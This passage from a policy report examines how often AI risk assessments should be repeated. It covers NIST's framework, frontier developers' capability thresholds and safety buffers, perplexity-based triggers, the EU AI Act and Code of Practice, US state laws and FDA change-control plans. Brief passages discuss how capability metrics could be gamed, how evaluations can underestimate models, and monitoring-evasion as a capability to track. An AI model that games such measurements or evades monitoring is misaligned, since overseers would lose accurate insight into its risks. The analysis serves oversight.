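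NIST wrote one framework for organisations as different as a hospital, the company that trains the hospital's model and a shop that uses AI to sort email. A monthly review would waste the shop's time and might be too slow for the developer. NIST describes acceptable risk as "highly contextual" and expects it to change over time. It wants organisations to follow their sector's rules where these exist, and to work out a reasonable risk tolerance themselves only where they don't. NIST also found no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk and warned that people can game a metric or rely on it in unexpected ways, so any threshold it set for everyone would have rested on measurements that many experts did not trust.

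The three-year rule for federal systems gives this defence some support, since a fixed interval for AI could well produce the same costly paperwork. NIST explicitly says that the actions in its framework are not a checklist.

The main objection to this approach appeared in a public comment on the framework's first draft, which NIST released on 17 March 2022. The commenter accepted that ongoing monitoring and periodic review were necessary, but argued that AI needed more. A system may adapt to its surroundings, its owner may introduce it in new countries, and standards bodies may revise their principles. An incident at one organisation may also call for a review at others with similar systems. The commenter wanted organisations to watch continuously for such changes, and wanted the findings to trigger an appropriate risk assessment and sometimes an automatic response.

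The final framework does some of what the commenter asked for. It covers monitoring in production, and Govern 1.5 keeps most of the draft's wording on monitoring and periodic review and adds that organisations should determine how often to review. But none of the nine subcategories links a signal from monitoring to a new assessment, which was the commenter's main request. Two years later, MP-4.1-008 in the Generative AI Profile came close to making that link for systems that come to be used in new domains. The Profile's use of incident databases also partly meets the commenter's suggestion of learning from other organisations' failures.

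NIST's defence is more convincing for intervals and thresholds than for triggers. NIST could have asked each organisation to write down which events would reopen an assessment without choosing the events itself, just as the Profile suggests criteria for switching a system off. That would not burden a small clinic, which could list a new model, a new use and a serious complaint on half a page. The current wording of Govern 1.5 gives an auditor no grounds to object if an organisation decides to review its process every five years.

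Stricter wording could help organisations that are willing to do the work. The hospital was willing, but it didn't have a written list of triggers until it had run the assistant for most of a year and come close to harming a patient. Stricter wording would change little for careless organisations, because they can ignore a voluntary framework altogether.

### The revision

When NIST published version 1.0, it expected to hold a formal review with outside input by 2028. According to an update notice now on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. None of these subjects appears in the nine subcategories on repetition, so the deletions alone would not change NIST's recommendations on reassessment.

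In 2026 NIST said the revised version was in progress but gave no publication date. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026, the day after the executive order on the term, but still listed the framework under its old name. The agency has started using the new term in other AI documents. In November NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against AI systems and their remedies, with comments open until 18 December.

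Some of NIST's other work suggests growing support for continuous monitoring. In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it presented as support for moving AI security to a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Even if the revised framework adopts NIST's model, the hospital will still have to decide what to monitor and how serious a change must be before it acts.

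NIST may give more specific advice in a supplement before it does so in the framework itself. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released a concept note on 7 April 2026 for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. NIST intends the profile to guide operators towards specific risk management practices. For a group of users with similar equipment and dangers, the agency could suggest reassessment intervals and triggers that would make little sense for everyone else.

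## The view that growth in capability should trigger assessment

NIST left the timing of assessments open, but the companies that train the most capable AI models have adopted a rule to test again when a model can do noticeably more than the last one they tested. They reason that the severe harm a model could cause depends mainly on its abilities, so a model that has improved a great deal needs a new assessment even if the last one was only two months ago, and one that has not improved can wait. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company policies on severe risks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the policies define capability thresholds, and nine cover how often to test.

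### Threshold, alarm and buffer

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or make a new decision. The developer sets it before any of its models reach it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains several. One is the ability to significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached either threshold would need much stronger protection against theft.

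Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help a student build a weapon, so they use easier or safer tasks instead. For research work, Anthropic chose software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model could not do a wide range of these on its own, Anthropic treated it as below the research thresholds. If it could, Anthropic would start testing for the thresholds themselves.

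The safety buffer is the margin between the test score that raises the alarm and the threshold itself. A developer needs one partly because a model can improve between rounds of tests, and partly because tests can underestimate a model. Drawing out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, takes time and skill. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers. An employee who worked on the policy later said that those tests had fallen significantly short, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds for the error not to matter. If the margin had been narrow, the same error could have hidden a dangerous model.

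### Anthropic's timetable from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. By Anthropic's definition, a model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the older one would have with four times the training computation. A developer could achieve this by doubling the computation and using algorithms that are twice as efficient. Anthropic describes how best to measure effective compute as an open research question.

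Anthropic set the three-month limit to account for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and new scaffolds. It once missed the limit by three days and said its teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

The 2024 policy also split assessment into two stages. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic explained that it counted these improvements in months because it did not yet have a metric for them. A model that met either threshold went through a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic aimed to complete,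 along with the resulting decision, within about a month. The executive in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at other times.

Anthropic dropped this arrangement in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model that the company thinks could pose significant extra risk.

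### How long a fourfold rise takes

If a developer's effective compute grows g-fold every year at a steady rate, it is g^t times its starting value after t years. A trigger set at fourfold growth is reached when g^t = 4, which gives t = ln 4 / ln g. The developer therefore tests once a year if g is 4 and about every seven months if g is 10. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives the example of a year in which effective compute grows ninefold, with three times as much computation and a threefold gain from algorithms. At double that pace, it would grow ninefold twice in a year, or 81-fold.

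The 2023 policy also mentioned a sixfold buffer, so the alarm should go off when a model has a sixth of the effective compute it would need to reach the threshold. In the worst case, a model falls just short of setting off the alarm in one test, and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. It can then grow only another 1.5-fold (6 divided by 4) before the model reaches the threshold, which takes ln 1.5 / ln g years.

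| Growth in effective compute per year | Fourfold trigger trips every | Time left in a sixfold buffer when it trips |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12 months | 3.5 months |
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

In the last row, a comprehensive assessment would leave only a few days to build safeguards. To be safe without stopping, a developer needs a buffer of at least 4 × g^T, where T is the number of years needed to finish the tests and put the safeguards in place. If that work takes six months, the buffer has to be 12-fold at the ninefold pace and 36-fold at the 81-fold pace. A developer therefore has to keep updating its buffer, based on a forecast of its own growth and an honest estimate of how slowly it builds safeguards.

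The alternative is to stop training while the work is done. Under Version 2.2, if a model still in training became as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until the security was ready. It could also allow less than fourfold growth before the next test if a model was just below a threshold.

Yearly averages can also hide how quickly computation grows within a single training run. A 100-day run at constant speed that ends with 12 times the computation of the last model tested, with no change in algorithms, would pass the fourfold mark on day 33 and the sixfold mark on day 50. Those 17 days are too short for a month of testing, so the developer would have to test earlier, pause, or start with a larger buffer.

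By the same formula, effective compute has to grow 16-fold a year for the 2024 policy's fourfold trigger to be reached as often as every six months. At any slower steady pace, the six-month limit comes first, so the policy works mostly as a half-yearly schedule, with the compute trigger there to catch an unusually large new model.

It is harder to work out which test score corresponds to a sixfold margin. Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though researchers disagree about how far developers can rely on that.

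A buffer measured in test points has the same weakness as one measured in effective compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024. At the new rate, a buffer that used to last a year would last just over six months.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it makes an unprecedented kind of threat possible, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development,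 even if it never plans to release the model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) uses Critical Capability Levels, each of which is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm. The levels cover misuse, automated AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions. The company looks for them with early warning evaluations, each of which has an alert threshold, a score at which the model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) discusses this arrangement, which also includes a safety buffer.

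The alert threshold is a sensible way to apply the arithmetic above, since a developer that expects fast growth or tests rarely should set it lower. But an outsider would need to know how often the company tests and how much growth it expects to judge whether the threshold is low enough. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's levels are defined by a date or an amount of computation. Anthropic's fourfold rule was cruder, but it gave outsiders a specific number.

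### What should trip the alarm

Raw computation is the easiest quantity to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is becoming a poor guide to ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. A trigger set at 10^26 operations would have missed those models. Effective compute corrects for better algorithms, but a developer has to measure performance to calculate it.

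Benchmark scores are closer to what the thresholds describe, but a benchmark stops measuring progress once models approach its maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. A developer that had decided to reassess after every ten-point rise would never have reassessed again after GPT-4. Combining many tests into one index delays the problem, as long as somebody keeps adding harder ones. The problem is worse for a safety buffer, because the developer needs tests that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few such tests remain.

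In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for tracking a different measure, how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. To score the model, evaluators take text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.69 means 50%.

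overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet. The best argument for his measure is that a falling loss, unlike a benchmark score, can signal that something may have changed without anyone having to guess what.

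On 22 November, Pachocki called for developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also called for "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up in capability, in an essay reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

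Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* includes Anthropic's loss curve and describes loss as an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Developers could also change the measured loss by altering how they train or measure, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers.

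Results from OpenAI's models support the first of these points. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, adds that GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A trigger based on loss might therefore have led to an assessment of GPT-4.5 but not of o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

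Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a loss-based measure misses. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The plausible range for that share is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' private models. If it did, a developer that tracked only loss would miss about half of its progress.

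Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. One model's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, for an average loss of 0.90 per token, and the other's divides it into 130, for an average of 0.69. The second model seems to have entered Pachocki's window only because its tokens are shorter. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that this effect would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Ivanov adjusted for the difference in tokens, so the problem can be solved if companies agree on a method and a shared set of texts.

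Deliberate gaming would be harder to deal with. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, which any limit would permit. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and his colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

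Most of these objections matter less if a company uses loss to trigger an assessment rather than to stop development. The company can compare its new model with its own older ones, so differences between companies don't matter. It also has less reason to cheat, because a false alarm leads to a round of testing rather than a halt to its most valuable project. Loss still doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so the company needs a second trigger for those. According to oaoage, Kaplan favours combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

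### Someone has to notice

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They argue that how often a company tests should not depend on its noticing a jump in capability. A company that promises to test more often when progress speeds up has to detect the change between tests, when it has the least information, so it is most likely to miss the jump that matters most.

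The companies can fairly reply that a developer can track loss throughout a pretraining run, so a fourfold rise in effective compute need not come as a surprise. That reply is weaker for a new scaffold or a better way of prompting, which may raise a model's abilities without anyone at the company running a test. The six-month limit in Anthropic's 2024 policy covered that gap, as long as the company kept track of the date.

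Critics doubted that the policy guaranteed even this. Anthropic promised to "routinely test models" in its preliminary assessments but did not say how often. Read strictly, the policy allowed the six months to pass without the check that would start a full assessment. The Anthropic employee replied that the policy already meant a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The critic who had raised the point accepted that this was the intention, but wanted wording from which an outsider could tell exactly what Anthropic had promised. Another commenter defended part of the change. The 2023 rule required Anthropic to finish each round within three months of the last, but nobody knows how long good tests will take, so it is easier to promise when a round will start.

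The critics were right about the wording, which Anthropic could easily have fixed by setting a date for each preliminary check and leaving the length of the full assessment open.

### Why version 3.0 moved back towards a calendar

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 assessment, version 3.0 extended regular reporting to all of Anthropic's public models.

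Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A Risk Report is due regardless of test results. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. Version 3.0 therefore no longer implies that Anthropic will pause when it cannot keep risk acceptable, although the company says it remains free to. A developer that keeps training while it builds safeguards needs a much larger buffer than one that pauses.

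Scheduled reviews also have weaknesses. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may behave better when they know a compliance review is coming. When an event triggers the review, the same effect makes staff most careful when the risk is highest, but problems can build up if no event occurs for a long time. Fixing a date does not make the judgement more independent either. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one.

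Whether the calendar is stricter than the old trigger depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, so even the latest permitted Risk Report arrives before a fourfold trigger would have tripped. If it grows 81-fold a year, it rises ninefold in six months, and the old trigger would have tripped in less than four months. Version 3.4 uses 81-fold growth in a year as an example of the doubled pace of progress that would count towards its threshold for automated AI research. A fixed interval is therefore least reliable in the situation that is the policy's main concern. Anthropic can still respond sooner through updates on individual models' risks between reports, and it revised the rules for these updates in May 2026.

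## The view that law should say which changes reopen an assessment

The case for legal triggers starts from developers' freedom to change their own. Anthropic relaxed its trigger in 2024 and dropped it in 2026 without needing anyone's permission. A developer that sets its own trigger also judges whether a change has met it and, like Anthropic with its capability thresholds, has a reason to decide that it has not. A legal trigger would bind competitors too, so a developer that stopped to test would fall less far behind them.

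The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two sets of rules on changes to AI. One covers the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the other covers AI systems with sensitive uses, such as choosing whom to hire.

### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that these models' abilities could cause. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign the Code must show compliance by other means.

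A signatory runs light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life, including before release. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, stage of development, who has access to the model, training compute, inference compute or affordances. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. Affordances are what a model's set-up allows it to do, such as searching the web or running code. A company might test after each doubling of training compute, before it connects the model to a browser, and before it lets the model work ten times longer on each question. Browser access and extra working time could each make the model more capable without further training.

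These are all examples, and the Code has no equivalent of Anthropic's old fourfold rule. Each signatory must choose its own trigger points, then describe and justify them in a safety framework that it shares with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

If the light tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident suggest a problem, the company tests more deeply or carries out a full assessment. In a full assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. That decision depends on risk tiers, which the company defines by measurable capabilities, and on a safety buffer like those in company policies. The Code sets no number for the buffer. If the risks are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

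Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold". For example, a company might argue that its model adds little to the danger of cyberattacks because it cannot break into a test network without human help. If the company lists unaided break-ins as a condition and the model later manages one, the company has already told the regulator that its argument fails. This requirement is probably the most useful idea in the chapter, because the company has to name its triggers before it knows which ones will be inconvenient.

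### When a Model Report needs an update

The rules for updates, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been "materially undermined". This can happen because a condition the company listed has come true, because the model's abilities have changed through further training, new tools or more inference compute, or because customers have built it into new kinds of product. A company may also have to update its report when the model has not changed, for instance after a serious incident with a similar model, or because better test methods cast doubt on the old results.

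Suppose a company releases its most capable model on 1 March and wants to add a tool on 1 May that lets the model run code. If the company considers this a material change, it must finish a full assessment and update the model's report before customers get the tool. If it does not, it can add the tool without doing so. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so the next update would be due by 1 September. They can skip this update if the model's abilities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed. The company's own judgement of what is material could therefore delay scrutiny of the code tool by four months, but not indefinitely.

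The AI Office receives each updated report within five business days of its completion. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems, at least on paper. These include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it to show that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

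A substantial modification reopens that assessment. A change is legally substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The text in the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment of the modified system even if only its current deployer will keep using it. A deployer that makes the modification takes over the provider's duties.

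Providers of systems that continue to learn after release can declare changes in advance. A change that the provider specified, assessed and documented at the start is not a substantial modification. The system must stay within the limits that the provider assessed.

CERRE tests these rules on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for junior shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that judges video recordings. If nobody planned for these changes, they are very likely a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the original software for all its vacancies, or retrain it each year on the latest twelve months of applications. It might use a setting that the vendor provides to lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview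 but not the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the language model inside the software.

Whether a change reopens an assessment depends partly on how broadly the vendor described its product in the first assessment. A vendor that plans for yearly retraining and a range of jobs has more to test at the start and less to reassess later. This trade-off is reasonable if the vendor does the extra testing, but it also gives vendors a reason to write vague descriptions.

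The rules also apply to one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate each patient's risk from an operation. A second vendor's system monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with more sensitive alarms for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its software on newer patients, as it had declared it would. The risk scores become more accurate for elderly people, but they no longer mean what they did when the second vendor tested its alarms. The ward system may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it and neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

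### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies needed for assessments were late. ComplexDiscovery gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The retailer's vendor therefore has about another year before the Act can require it to reassess anything.

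Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the amendments did not defer the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Official advice on what counts as a substantial modification has been slow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, deal only with whether a system is high-risk and will not be binding. In June, according to CERRE, the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on modification.

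### California and New York

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that the two laws treat changes to models in nearly the same way. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model. A substantially modified model may also require disclosure, but each developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is large enough.

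| Subject | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria for a substantial modification | The developer, in its published framework | The developer, in its published framework |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury |
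| Registration of developers | None | A statement to the state, renewed every two years |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes, for staff who work on safety risks | None |

Neither law contains the kind of trigger that supporters of this view want. Developers must publish a trigger, which lets outsiders criticise a weak one, and the quarterly summary informs regulators about internal use whatever the developer decides. But a company can set a very high bar for "substantial" and still follow its own framework.

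### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a version of this problem for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve a device as a fixed product, which worked poorly for software that learns from new data. It now accepts a predetermined change control plan. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the plan's two parts, a list of the changes the maker expects to make and a protocol for making and testing them safely. The maker also monitors how the device performs in real use. If a change falls outside the plan, the maker may have to seek a new FDA decision.

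A hypothetical software product reads brain scans of suspected stroke patients and advises a doctor to treat the patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or wait and look again. The maker's plan permits only retraining the software on newer scans of the same type and adjusting the score at which it recommends a transfer. The maker must test each new version on 2,000 stored scans that show a blocked artery, 700 of them from patients over 75. The new version must find at least 92% of the blockages overall, and its detection rate must not fall more than two percentage points below that of the FDA-cleared version in any age group. The maker also sets a limit on false alarms. The plan does not cover use on children, a new type of scan, or any version that orders a transfer without a doctor.

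A year later the hospitals update their scanners, the images look slightly different, and the maker retrains the software. Detection rises from 93% to 94% overall, but among patients over 75 it falls from 92% (644 of 700 blockages) to 89% (623 of 700). The maker cannot release this version, even though it is better on average, so it adds more scans from older patients to the training data and tries again. When a version passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA. The two don't have to argue about whether the change was material, because they settled that before the first sale.

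The plan works because the software has one job, and doctors know what its worst mistakes look like. A company that trains general-purpose models could write similar plans for routine changes, such as adjusting a filter or making answers shorter. Writing one for a large new training run would be much harder, because the company can describe the change but can't list everything the model might learn from it.

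### Ten small changes

Any rule that exempts small changes must account for their cumulative effect. Suppose a law requires a new assessment when a model's score on a set of difficult tasks rises by more than 5%, and a developer releases ten updates that each raise the score by 3%. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, none of the updates triggers a new assessment, even though together they raise the score by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

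The remedy is to compare each version with the last fully assessed one. The increase is then 3% after the first update and 6.1% after the second (1.03 × 1.03 = 1.061), which triggers a full assessment. The newly assessed version becomes the baseline. Over ten updates, the developer would carry out five assessments instead of none.

Comparing over a longer period also makes real gains easier to distinguish from random error. Suppose a model solves 500 of 1,000 tasks, and the developer draws fresh tasks for each round. Two rounds on an identical model will typically differ by about 22 tasks, so a true gain of 3%, or 15 tasks, would be hard to detect. Ten updates with that gain would add 172 tasks, which would be obvious. Random error is also a reason not to set the trigger too low. A 5% trigger is only 25 tasks here, and chance would set it off about one time in eight when nothing had changed.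 Reducing that to one time in forty would take about 3,100 tasks per round.

Kwon and Casper find that current laws allow this kind of drift. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, yet if the company calls each step immaterial, it doesn't have to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. They see the same weakness in the EU Code. A regulator could use the Code's wording against such drift, because the test is whether the explanation in the last Model Report still holds, and ten small changes can undermine that explanation as much as one large change. But a company that reviews its updates one by one may never apply the test to all ten together.

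### Changes that users need to know about

Ferrario and Hatherley build the longer comparison into a formal rule, though for a different purpose. They are concerned with update opacity, which arises when users cannot tell why a system now answers the same input differently. Their rule covers updates too small to reopen the legal assessment but large enough to mislead someone who has learned to work with the old version.

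They represent a system at time t as a list of measurements, m(t), which might cover accuracy, stability and performance for particular groups. The provider calculates the distance between the measurements at deployment, m(t₀), and those after each update, m(tᵢ). The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, the provider tells users about the update.

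In their own example, which is also a stroke system, the provider retrains the system after a scanner upgrade. Average performance improves slightly, but the system starts to recommend transfers more often for some elderly patients. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.93 and the share of patients over 75 whom the system would transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The distance is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, which exceeds a threshold ε of 0.05, so doctors see a notice on screen that advice for older patients may differ. The choice of measurements matters at least as much as the threshold, because if the provider had measured only accuracy, the distance would be 0.01 and doctors would see no notice.

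Ferrario and Hatherley always measure a system's change from deployment. Once the system has drifted past the threshold, every later update triggers the rule again unless the system moves back towards its starting point. These repeated triggers may be acceptable if each requires only a short notice, but they would be wasteful if each required a full assessment. A law on reassessment should therefore reset the baseline after each assessment.

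### Models that never leave the company

Developers also use their own models internally, often with fewer safeguards and more access than any customer gets. Such a model may write code for its successor. Kwon and Casper argue that laws designed around product releases miss much of this internal use. A public model has versions and release dates, whereas staff can adjust an internal one every day, copy it and develop each copy differently. The company may come to rely on an experimental model without anyone deciding to deploy it.

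The EU rules probably cover most models used only inside a company, because the AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. For an internal model, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. In California and New York, developers must review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would ban the deployment of models whose developers had not complied, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model used only internally.

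Kwon and Casper discuss two kinds of trigger that could close the gap. One depends on how the company uses the model, for example whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This trigger is closely tied to the danger, but a regulator would have to rely on the company's account of that use. The other is mechanical, such as a cap on the total inference compute a model may use before an assessment. A regulator could check that more easily, but a model that sorts documents all day might reach the cap long before a more dangerous one that runs rarely.

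### Whose judgement counts

Critics of legal triggers reply that no wording can remove the need to judge which changes are material. CERRE wants the AI Office to publish criteria, lists of changes that do and do not count, and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. It still expects case-by-case decisions. Ferrario and Hatherley also accept that no single method can determine the right measurements and thresholds for every system.

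A numerical threshold written into law removes the need for judgement only until it goes out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability.

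Legal triggers can be worthwhile even though, as the critics rightly say, they still require judgement. Lawmakers can require a company to make its judgement early, as the FDA does when it agrees a plan before any update exists, and they can have changes measured against a fixed baseline so that small ones add up. They can also hold the company accountable for its decision. Under Ferrario and Hatherley's scheme, a provider that classes an update as too small to mention keeps a record of that decision, which a reviewer can examine if a patient is later harmed.

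California and New York ask developers for summaries of their internal risk assessments but not for the test results behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way in either law to check the summaries. A regulator who suspects that ten minor updates amounted to a major one would have only the developer's account as evidence.

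## The view that every safety conclusion should expire unless renewed

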